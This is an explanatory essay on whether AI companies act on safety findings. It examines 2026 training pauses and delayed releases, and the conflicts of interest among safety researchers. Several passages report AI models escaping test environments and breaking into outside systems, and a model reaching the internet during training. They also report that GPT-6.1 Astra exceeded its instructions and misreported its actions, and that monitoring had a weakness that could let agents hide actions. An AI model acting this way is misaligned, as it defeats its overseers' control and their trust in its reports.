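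California's SB 53 now gives large developers another reason to revise their safety frameworks. A developer that breaks its own published framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, so if it expects to break a promise, it has a reason to delete it first. This probably doesn't explain Anthropic's decision, because Anthropic had already written a separate document to satisfy such laws, and the fine is tiny for a company of its size. Still, governance researchers proposed safety frameworks as voluntary documents, and within three years a state had made it illegal for the largest developers to ignore them.

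One promise in the new policy could help to settle the question. Anthropic says that if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay for as long as it needs to make a strong case for safety, or until its lead is gone. In that situation, it could not cite competition as a reason to proceed. But Anthropic itself decides whether it is far enough ahead for the promise to apply.

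## Pauses, delays and refusals that cost companies money

Anthropic has held back one powerful model while it was ahead of its rivals. Dario Amodei says the company had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026, the month its new policy took effect, but did not make them generally available until June. OpenAI and Meta also delayed models that year, and OpenAI twice stopped part of its training. These are the strongest cases against the claim that AI development continues whatever safety research finds, provided that the companies delayed or paused for safety reasons and gave something up by doing so.

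| Decision in 2026 | Trigger | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos-class models | The models' hacking ability | About four months | Use by selected partners |
| OpenAI pauses some training | Its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Smaller training runs |
| OpenAI delays GPT-6 Astra | Tests suggested critical hacking ability | 27 days from announcement to first release | Work that met stricter security rules |
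| Anthropic pauses some training environments | Its models broke into outside systems | Several weeks | Its other training |
| OpenAI pauses training again | A model in training reached the internet | 11 days | Work on less capable models |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests found that it exceeded its instructions and misreported its actions | Release cancelled | Further training of the same base model |

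### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

Until June, Anthropic offered its Mythos-class models only to a limited set of partners, who used them to find and fix weaknesses in software. In a public reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei says that selling the models to everyone would have made more economic sense, and that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He adds that many companies secured their systems before models with such abilities became widely available.

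Anthropic delayed sales of Mythos because of what its tests suggested customers might do with it, although no customer had caused a disaster. The company could still develop its next models.

Other motives could explain part of the decision. A restricted release attracts attention, as Olson argued, and a company that sold a powerful hacking tool to everyone might face lawsuits. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve a large new model to all its customers, since by Amodei's account its revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. A chip shortage would explain a slow launch, but not why the company chose partners for their work on cyberdefence or waited for stronger safeguards. Safety most likely determined the form of the release, though a chip shortage may have made the delay cost Anthropic less than Amodei suggests.

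### The dispute with the Department of War

That February, Anthropic also refused to let the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In an interview published by The Singju Post, Amodei said the government normally uses this label against foreign adversaries. Anthropic was the first American company to receive it, according to *An interview with Dario Amodei* (2026).

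The label could also make other customers wary of Anthropic, so more than one contract was at risk. Amodei apologised for how he had handled the dispute but still planned to sue, saying the label could have a "chilling" effect on the business. The blogger Philipp Dubach notes that a federal court issued an injunction in the case in March.

Publicity is a weak explanation here. A public stand on principle may please staff and some customers, but few companies would antagonize the US government for that reason. Anthropic also offered to keep supplying the department for as long as it needed to move to a competitor, which reduced the disruption to the military but did not save the contract.

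The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will lose money over a principle. It is much weaker evidence that safety research influences development, because Anthropic's opposition to mass surveillance did not come from a test result, and the refusal did not slow the training of any model. The refusal is also in tension with Anthropic's reason for building advanced AI, which is that less careful companies would do so anyway. Anthropic expected a competitor to take over the military work and still refused to do it. The company could reply that refusing to help with a specific abuse differs from giving up its influence over the whole technology, but it evidently doesn't accept "someone else will do it" as a sufficient reason in every case.

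### OpenAI's pause in August

In July, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks that let them execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from scores for its attempts) on the latest models it meant to release.

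OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the break-in and to early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the break-in, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. Smaller training runs, other research and the company's products continued, according to Fortune (2026).

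OpenAI wrote that the new security rules had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no sum. It did estimate that its expanded monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. OpenAI will pay for this monitoring long after the two-week pause ends, so it is better evidence of a lasting change than the pause. Fortune reported in September that the company also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack.

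OpenAI's tests led it to delay Astra. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out the Critical level and would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) points out that OpenAI's safety framework, first published in 2023, required the slowdown. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and began releasing the model to selected organisations two days later.

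Although the delay lasted only 27 days, OpenAI used it to change the product. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the new model refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. It also warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, which is a commercial cost.

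OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, but Britain's AI Security Institute found that it was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's filters for hacking switched off, according to The Next Web, so the result doesn't show how the public product behaves. But it casts doubt on OpenAI's claim that the model itself had become safer, because filters only block bad behaviour that the model is still inclined to produce.

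Sam Altman said OpenAI had always promised to act if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety work. The company also had legal and political reasons to slow down. Congress was considering the AI Kill Switch Act, which a page from Rep. Lieu's office discusses alongside the new controls on Astra. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and investors might not forgive a second break-in.

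Safety findings still matter when a company acts out of fear of lawsuits or regulation. If its lawyers read a worrying test result and tell the company to stop, the research has affected the decision, even if nobody involved cares about safety. It would then be false to say that the company ignores safety research, but it might not act on a finding that carried no legal risk.

### OpenAI's second pause

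On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet during training. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In August the company had said that staff should pause any activity that triggered a top-priority alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this alert was top-priority, OpenAI responded more slowly than its own rule required.

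OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped letting them use tools. Accounts differ on when this happened. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press story, dates the decision to 25 September, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI says it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which would put the start on 20 September.

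The date matters because OpenAI was responding to the escape if it paused work on 20 September, but could have been responding to embarrassing news if it paused on 25 September. It may also have stopped some work on the 20th and the rest on the 25th.

During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet, which OpenAI says it fixed before it resumed training. On 23 October, three weeks after the event, it announced that training had resumed. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes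 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

A shortage of computing power is unlikely to explain either pause, because pausing a training run wastes expensive chips unless the company can quickly put them to other uses. Security is a much more plausible alternative explanation, since a company would want to fix a hole in its own network even if it didn't care about alignment.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

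OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had improved in other ways, notably by giving up less easily on hard tasks, so OpenAI had to choose between a more persistent model and one that stayed within its limits.

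The cancellation is stronger evidence than the two training pauses in one respect, because OpenAI acted on its tests before the model had harmed any customer. The timing was also bad for publicity. The news broke the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference and the same day Anthropic launched a new model, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

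But safety and commercial interest both favored waiting, since a business won't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then gives a false account of its work. Waiting was also easier for OpenAI because it had begun selling GPT-6 Astra only that month and planned to train the same base model further for later versions. It therefore lost a product launch, and perhaps some customers, but kept most of its investment.

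Asianet Newsable also reports that Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI in June and was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without external safety checks, and that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. These pressures make the cancellation easier to explain, but under them a company that cared only about appearances would also have had a reason to keep quiet about the deception. OpenAI instead told a newspaper that its model was less honest than the previous version, which gave its opponents evidence to use in court.

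### Smaller pauses at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic also paused some training that summer, after its own models had broken into outside systems during tests. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compared Anthropic's response with OpenAI's. Anthropic said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

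Two weeks before that post, Anthropic had said its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Both statements can be true, because a company can stop training a model in the riskiest environments and continue in others. But the pause was much narrower than the word suggests, and OpenAI's may have been too.

Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to the Indian broadcaster ETV Bharat. He mentioned the delay while suggesting the industry didn't need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to make Meta look capable of restraining itself. His remark is weak evidence unless Meta shows what its tests found and what it changed as a result.

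### Accidents and predictions

OpenAI would probably have paused some training after the break-in at Hugging Face even if safety research had never existed, because the harm was already obvious. Research plays a larger part when a company bears the cost of a pause because experts have found a danger that the public can't yet see.

Astra's delay, the restrictions on Mythos and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra all followed safety tests. In each case, researchers looked for a dangerous ability or tendency in a model and found signs of it, and the company changed its plans. Astra's delay is the clearest example of governance research affecting a company's decision, because OpenAI had written the threshold and the required response into its framework before the model existed. These cases contradict the claim that companies ignore whatever safety research finds.

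Critics can still make the narrower argument that safety findings change a product's safeguards and release date but not whether a company builds it. Within a month, OpenAI had restarted its largest training run and then released Astra, and it kept the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic released Mythos-class models in June. None of the companies announced that it had permanently given up a line of research because of its safety team's findings, although OpenAI deactivated one model after an accident.

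Research also helps companies notice accidents. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and the company established on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. In September, its expanded monitoring caught an escaping model within 15 minutes. This monitoring covers a model's written reasoning and internal activity, and draws on methods that safety researchers developed. Without them, OpenAI might have continued training in September because it didn't know that anything was wrong.

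The accidents also made later warnings easier to believe. After July, an OpenAI researcher who predicted that a model might break out of its environment could point to one that had. The accident therefore probably influenced some of the decisions to stop because of a prediction. Mythos is the exception, since Anthropic restricted it months before the Hugging Face attack.

### Calvin's and Amodei's lists

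In October, Nathan Calvin, the lawyer who had criticised Anthropic's draft bill, asked what kind of company Anthropic really was and listed nine recent actions that seemed to contradict its talk of safety. Mowshowitz reproduces the list and summarises Amodei's answers.

| Calvin's complaint | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team to design Anthropic's own chips | Ordinary business, begun before the call to slow down |
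| Deals for $500 billion of computing power | The same |
| Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks | The same |
| Heavy spending on computing power to speed up AI research | The same |
| A safety policy without the promise to stop alone | Necessary flexibility |
| A weaker legal compliance framework, with nothing binding on internal use of models | Necessary flexibility |
| A letter telling Congress that its models' break-ins were mainly due to a misconfigured test | Could have handled it better |
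| The comment "you can't do safety from second place", made after the White House accord | Could have handled it better |
| A draft bill that would override important state laws | Could have handled it better |

Amodei accepted responsibility for the last three, and Anthropic had already withdrawn the claim in its letter. His answer to the first four, that the projects began before the call to slow down, is less satisfactory. It explains why Anthropic started them, but not why the company would continue them at the same speed afterwards.

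Amodei replied with his own list of actions that he said had cost Anthropic money in the past year and greatly improved safety. Besides the Mythos delay and the dispute with the Department of War, it includes:

- **Legislation:** supporting California's SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, and arguing for a stronger version than the one that passed.
- **Biological safeguards:** using filters so strict that they block legitimate biologists, which rivals mention when they sell their own models.
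- **Power to block releases:** publicly asking in June for the government to have this power, for which he says critics attacked the company intensely.
- **China:** supporting limits on chip exports despite objections from business partners, and refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control.
- **Disclosure:** publishing long reports on its models and their risks.
- **Donation:** recently giving 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund.

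Mowshowitz accepts that these actions had a substantial cost, but thinks other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to take several of them. Amodei noted that Calvin had already acknowledged the company's reports and public advocacy.

The biological filters are among the strongest items on Amodei's list. Anthropic loses customers because of them every day, and it can't easily recover the loss through publicity because the people who notice the filters are the biologists annoyed by them. The items on China are weaker because export limits also slow Anthropic's Chinese rivals. Amodei acknowledged that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each item.

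Amodei's support for a government power to block models is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's draft bill, which would have made that power very difficult to use. Shakeel Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that the bill read like business interests winning out over safety. Amodei's essay may have lost Anthropic goodwill, but the company can't claim full credit for advocating the power after proposing such a bill.

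The two lists can both be accurate. Amodei's shows that Anthropic gives up money for safety, while most of Calvin's complaints concern speed and the rules that might limit it. The Mythos delay held back sales, and nothing else on Amodei's list clearly slowed the development of Anthropic's next model. Amodei would say this is how the race to the top works, since Anthropic has to stay at the frontier to influence its rivals, and its sacrifices are meant to improve how it builds AI. Someone who rejects that strategy could accept every item on his list and still think Anthropic was making the danger worse.

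### Calls to slow the whole industry

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a worldwide system for pausing development of the most advanced AI, on the condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. OpenAI suggested an international body that could slow development if necessary, an idea it had first proposed in 2023. Daily Sabah reported that observers thought Anthropic's condition would be almost impossible to meet soon. At the time, both companies were releasing new models every four to six weeks.

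Employees called for a slower pace in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", and on 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, his essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right".

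President Trump disagreed, telling reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" and that people wanted to stop its progress because it was leading China. Without the government, the companies would find it hard to enforce a general slowdown, and some might never join.

When a company promises to pause only if its rivals do, it loses no money until they agree, and it may be confident that they won't. Suppose a pause depends on four rivals, each with an independent 50% chance of agreeing. If all four must agree, the company has a one in sixteen chance of having to pause. If any two are enough, the chance rises to eleven in sixteen. The condition therefore gives outsiders some evidence of whether the company wants a pause, because a company that does has a reason to choose terms its rivals might meet.

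Conditional offers are still useful, since nobody can negotiate an agreement if every company refuses to discuss one, but they aren't evidence that a company is willing to make a sacrifice. The promise about evaluators is better evidence because it doesn't depend on rivals and could embarrass the company. METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI was a small example of what outsiders can find when a company gives them access.

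OpenAI's pauses also weaken the excuse that no company can stop alone. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training for about 25 days in total, without asking any competitor to do the same, and remained one of the leading companies. But a pause of a few weeks costs much less than a pause of a year, so this doesn't show that a company could stop alone for as long as a difficult alignment problem might take to solve.

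Anthropic could have used its draft bill to ask Congress for the coordination that Amodei wanted. When the bill leaked, five weeks after Amodei's essay, Anthony Cimino said that some ideas, including those on pacing, were so new that the company was still working out "if or how" to turn them into law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that circulating a bill means telling legislators what you want, and that offering this one as late as September was a very bad sign. Anthropic has promised a revised bill, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. That bill would be a fairer test of the company's support for a slowdown, since novelty would no longer be much of an excuse for leaving one out.

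## Sincere belief, self-deception and financial interest

Amodei admitted that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for every sacrifice on his list. Critics can also suspect individual researchers of ulterior motives. But Ahmed found most of the people she interviewed earnest, and Coxon says his former colleagues really fear what they are building. Deliberate deceit therefore probably explains little of what the field does. Self-deception is more plausible. Researchers who rely on AI companies for money, interesting work or friends may persuade themselves that helping those companies is the responsible thing to do.

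### How motivated reasoning works

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, by the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), is the best-known account of how people come to believe what suits them. Kunda argued that people who want to be accurate use the methods of judgement they think best, while people who want a particular conclusion use the beliefs and methods most likely to produce it. They still try to be rational, and accept the conclusion only if they can build a case for it that would persuade an impartial observer. For example, a student who wants to expect good marks may remember her past successes more easily than her failures, without noticing that her search of her memory was one-sided or that she could have made a case for the opposite view.

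In a 1987 experiment by Kunda, people were more skeptical of a health article when they had something to lose if it was true. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. A prior belief that caffeine was safe doesn't seem to explain this difference, because men who consumed a lot presumably held the same belief but were no more doubtful than other men. The women's doubts also appeared only when the article described the health risks as serious.

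A later experiment by Kunda and B. R. Sherman showed how this happens. Their subjects read a detailed account of a study in which caffeine either sped up or slowed down a serious disease. Those who didn't want to believe the result listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated the methods less sound, but they could still tell the stronger parts of the study from the weaker ones.

If Kunda is right, self-deception is a bigger danger in the field's strategic arguments than in its test results. A safety researcher would find it hard to convince herself that a model is harmless after watching it explain how to make a weapon. She could much more easily convince herself that a rival would have built the model anyway, or that her employer's good influence outweighs the speed it adds to the race. Nobody can measure either precisely, so she can nearly always build a plausible case for staying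 in her job.

Expertise does not protect people much from motivated reasoning. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Dan Kahan, who studies how people judge evidence about risk, says that even expert scientists sometimes rate evidence by whether it supports the conclusions they hope for. But in experiments Kunda describes, people showed less bias when they expected to justify their judgements to others, provided they knew this before they saw the evidence. The Anthropic employee who wrote down in advance which company actions would be grounds for resigning used a similar safeguard, though it would work better if somebody else had a copy.

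### Why a suspect motive doesn't make a belief false

Rejecting a claim merely because of how someone came to believe it is called the genetic fallacy. An Anthropic shareholder may have a strong motive for believing that a rival would have built the same model, but the claim may still be true, and outsiders can test it against the rival's plans.

Researchers' sincerity is also weak evidence that their work does more than justify AI development. Larkfield's researchers were sincere, and the chief executive overruled them anyway. Sincere researchers can also make AI development look more acceptable than dishonest ones could.

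Motives matter when outsiders have to take someone's word. Suppose two evaluators each test 50 safe models and 50 dangerous ones. Both are honest, but one owns shares in the developer and, without noticing, rates models as safe when unsure.

| | Evaluator without shares | Evaluator with shares |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models she clears | 45 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Dangerous models she clears | 10 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
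| Chance that a model she clears is safe | 82% | 62% |
| Chance that a model she warns about is dangerous | 89% | 91% |

In this example, the shareholder's reassurance is much weaker evidence than her colleague's, but her warnings are slightly stronger evidence. When a company's own staff say that its technology is dangerous or that they don't know how to control it, their financial interest is a reason to take them more seriously. The reverse is true of a campaigner whose salary depends on public alarm, who would be most credible when admitting that some danger has shrunk.

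### How sponsors influence medical research

The best evidence that money shifts conclusions comes from medicine. A review by Lundh and colleagues, summarised in Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, covered 75 papers comparing studies sponsored by drug and medical device makers with studies that had other sponsors.

| Finding | How often in company-sponsored studies, compared with others | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
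|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product worked | 1.27 times | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 times | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 times | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Conclusions that matched the results | 0.83 times | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 | Not given |

If 50 out of 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 out of 100 company-sponsored ones would. The figure for harms is too uncertain to show a difference, because its interval extends well below and well above 1.

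The company-sponsored studies scored about the same as the others on most standard checks of quality, and better on blinding, which means preventing patients or doctors from knowing who received which treatment. A reader who checked only the methods would therefore have missed the problem. According to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, and her colleagues say a sponsor can influence many parts of a study, including its design and analysis, how researchers frame the question, which results they report and how they present their conclusions.

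A less worrying explanation is that companies mostly pay for trials of products they already expect to work. The reviewers concluded that sponsorship itself leads to more favourable findings, but comparing published studies can't completely rule out this other explanation. However, companies' choice of which trials to fund can't explain why sponsored studies' conclusions matched their own results less often.

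### Company money in AI research

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) asked whether technology companies influence academic research on AI ethics as tobacco companies once influenced research on health. By 1986, the tobacco industry's research council claimed to have spent more than $130 million on independent research, leading to nearly 2,600 papers. Much of this was good science, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the effects of smoking, and the people in charge, often lawyers, refused proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous. Paying for sound research on other subjects gave the industry respectability, and in a 1990 trial, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the council had supported.

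Abdalla and Abdalla then checked the published records of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for funding from companies. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received grants or awards directly from large technology companies. Among those who had published at least one paper on AI ethics, 19 out of 33 (58%) had. Counting past jobs and funding received as a student raised this to 32 out of 33 (97%). They found that 10 of 17 opinion articles on AI's effects on society in the journals *Nature* and *Science* had at least one author with a financial tie to these companies.

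Their figures don't suggest that companies singled out ethicists. Among all AI professors whose funding was known, 48 out of 83 had received direct company money, which is also 58%. The 97% includes anyone who had ever been an intern. Abdalla and Abdalla could not classify another 16 ethics researchers, who had not published enough about their funding. The four elite universities they studied may also not resemble the rest.

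Abdalla and Abdalla also acknowledge that the tobacco comparison is imperfect. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and damage to democracy is harder to trace to its cause than a death from lung cancer. Lawsuits exposed the tobacco companies' internal documents, but nobody has comparable evidence on technology companies, so they don't claim that the influence is deliberate. They say they chose the comparison partly because people react strongly against tobacco money. That reaction may make complacent academics pay attention, but it may also make readers more confident than the evidence justifies.

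No published study appears to have measured how far company money changes the conclusions of AI safety research. The closest studies measure other things:

- **Authorship:** Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on language processing. Almost 28% had an author from industry, rising to more than a third in 2024. They did not compare the papers' conclusions.
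- **Citations:** Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that industry-funded AI papers increasingly cite one another. This could mean that their authors share unexamined assumptions, or only that they work on similar problems.
- **Disclosure:** *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that five of the 17 authors of a prominent article on AI policy had company positions that the article did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta.
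- **Trust:** In a randomised survey of economists and the American public, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, found that a conflict of interest reduced trust in an economics paper by 28% on average. This shows how much readers expect bias, not how much there is.

The effect found in medicine might be smaller in AI safety, because a drug trial evaluates a product that the sponsor sells, while a paper on interpretability may not affect whether anyone buys a chatbot. But it might be larger, because drug regulators can demand data from a trial, while companies that study their own AI models control most of what outsiders can see.

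Researchers could find out more fairly easily by repeating Sherman and Kunda's experiment with safety researchers, some of whom own shares in AI companies. The participants would assess studies that use identical methods but reach opposite conclusions about whether a pause would reduce risk. If only the shareholders rated the methods as weaker when the study favoured a pause, money would be a likely cause. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing what researchers publish before and after they join a company, which would help separate the effect of the job from the views that led them to take it.

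### Shares, enjoyable work and friendships

Many researchers at AI companies receive part of their pay in shares, which can bias them toward some conclusions about safety and against others. A shareholder loses money if a model causes a disaster, so she has a good reason to look for faults that the company can fix. She has much less reason to conclude that the company should stop training large models for two years. A field full of shareholders could therefore be excellent at finding faults but slow to recommend a stop to training.

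Some funders have similar interests. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic, and Tallinn spends his profits on AI safety. Giving the money away reduces the personal temptation, but a donor who wants to give more still gains when the company grows. People who own no shares can also have a financial interest. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so a researcher at a small non-profit may be hoping for a grant whose size depends on Anthropic's share price.

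Other attractions are not financial. Many safety researchers trained in machine learning and like doing it. They may conclude that the best way to make AI safe is to experiment on the newest models, which is also the work they enjoy most. A long pause would end some of that work. But someone who only wanted enjoyable work could find plenty that doesn't involve thinking about human extinction. Enjoyment therefore better explains why researchers prefer certain methods than why they work on safety at all.

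Friendship may matter as much as either. Bosten and Kleinberg point out that personal relationships with people at a company can also create a conflict of interest. The safety community is small, and people often move between its funders, non-profits and companies. Karnofsky used to run the community's largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president and now works for the company. A researcher who reviews Anthropic's safety work may be judging the work of an old friend or a future employer. Her ties to the company may help her understand how it really operates, but they also make her opinion less independent.

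### The resignations of Kokotajlo and Coxon

If money and friendship keep people at AI companies, those who leave despite a financial risk give some evidence of what they believe. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he said his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements that May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's earned shares. Kokotajlo could not have counted on this when he refused, so it doesn't weaken the evidence that he was sincere.

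Jacob Coxon gave up less existing wealth. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. He said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", but he still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He also said he was leaving the industry altogether, which probably costs a 27-year-old with his experience far more than the Anthropic shares. Other researchers have resigned over safety, particularly from Google, but Mills notes that they had worked there for years and had presumably received their shares.

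Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, rather than on safety, so he helped make AI more capable. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that he had moved to Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety. His career supports the critics' claim that this reputation helps the company recruit people who speed up AI development. But he had already been doing the same work at OpenAI, so Anthropic's reputation helped draw him from a competitor rather than into the industry.

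His account of Anthropic is also more moderate than his announcement, in which he said both companies were "gambling with our lives". He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but expected that pressure to race would eventually lead it to cut corners. He described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help staff justify continuing. This is first-hand evidence of motivated reasoning, though from someone who spent only four months there. In his post, as translated in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he asked researchers at AI companies whether they should keep their heads down and tell themselves that it was happening anyway.

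These resignations show that both men meant what they said, but not that either was right about the danger, since people have given up more for beliefs that turned out to be false. The small number of similar resignations at Anthropic is also hard to interpret. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Coxon was among the first to leave Anthropic over the risks of AI, while several people had left OpenAI and other companies for that reason. Anthropic's staff may trust their employer more, or may find it easier to justify staying.

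### Researchers who share the fear and stay

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one.

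Hubinger's statement deserves extra weight because his employer gains little from an admission that its central safety problem is unsolved. It also contradicts the idea that safety staff exist to reassure the public. It is weaker evidence about his decision to stay, because he and Coxon seem to agree about the danger but disagree about what a person in their position should do, and an employee's salary, shares and friendships would be most likely to influence that second judgment. Stanciuc sees a trap rather than hypocrisy, since everyone fears that stopping alone would give the lead to somebody less worried. That may be true, but people can also be more easily convinced that they are trapped when they don't want to leave.

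The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained a similar choice in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, Going to Anthropic* (2025). He wrote that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He joined anyway, to help shape the character and values of Anthropic's Claude models, because he thought he could do more good there than elsewhere. He did not claim that a wise civilisation would build such systems this way, and he saw the possibility that the job would distort his views as a real drawback.

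Carlsmith's essay doesn't read like the work of someone hiding unwelcome facts from himself, but under Kunda's theory a person can be biased without doing that. A thoughtful person can accept every alarming premise and still be biased about how much difference his own work will make, the part of Carlsmith's argument that readers are least able to check. The best test of his reasoning is whether he would leave if Anthropic ignored him, and that decision would be harder after several years of receiving shares than on the day he joined.

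### The critics' own interests

Critics of AI companies also have livelihoods to protect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares runs, depends on donors who share its alarm. It reportedly pays Eliezer Yudkowsky about $600,000 a year and Soares about $235,000. If they announced that the danger had passed, much of that money would probably stop. Academics may also benefit from criticism. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay on the Open Questions blog, argues that the vast majority of work in AI ethics is negative, partly because of what helps philosophers advance professionally.

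There is little evidence that money formed Yudkowsky's opinions. He held similar views when they earned him little, and Soares, a former Google engineer, could probably earn more in industry. Yudkowsky has also changed his organisation's direction twice. It began by trying to build advanced AI, switched to alignment when he decided that such systems might be dangerous, and later moved from technical research to public warnings. He says a donor once gave him cryptocurrency partly so that he could afford to change his mind again.

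People who dismiss the danger can have more money at stake. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that hopes to eventually automate all valuable work in the economy, have argued publicly that the case for AI catastrophe is weak. They could become extremely rich if the company succeeds. One of them has replied that he was disputing AI risk years before he thought of starting the company, and that he could have kept quiet if he cared only about profit. Like company leaders' early warnings, such a record can show that money did not create a belief, but it cannot show whether money now makes the belief harder to give up.

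Companies can also question research because of who funds it when that suits them. Google questioned the work of the Campaign for Accountability because Oracle, which had an interest in hurting Google, was paying for it. Abdalla and Abdalla observe that they make the same argument about academics whom Google funds. In the Discover interview, Kahan says that motivated reasoning is a humbling idea unless we see it only in people who disagree with us.

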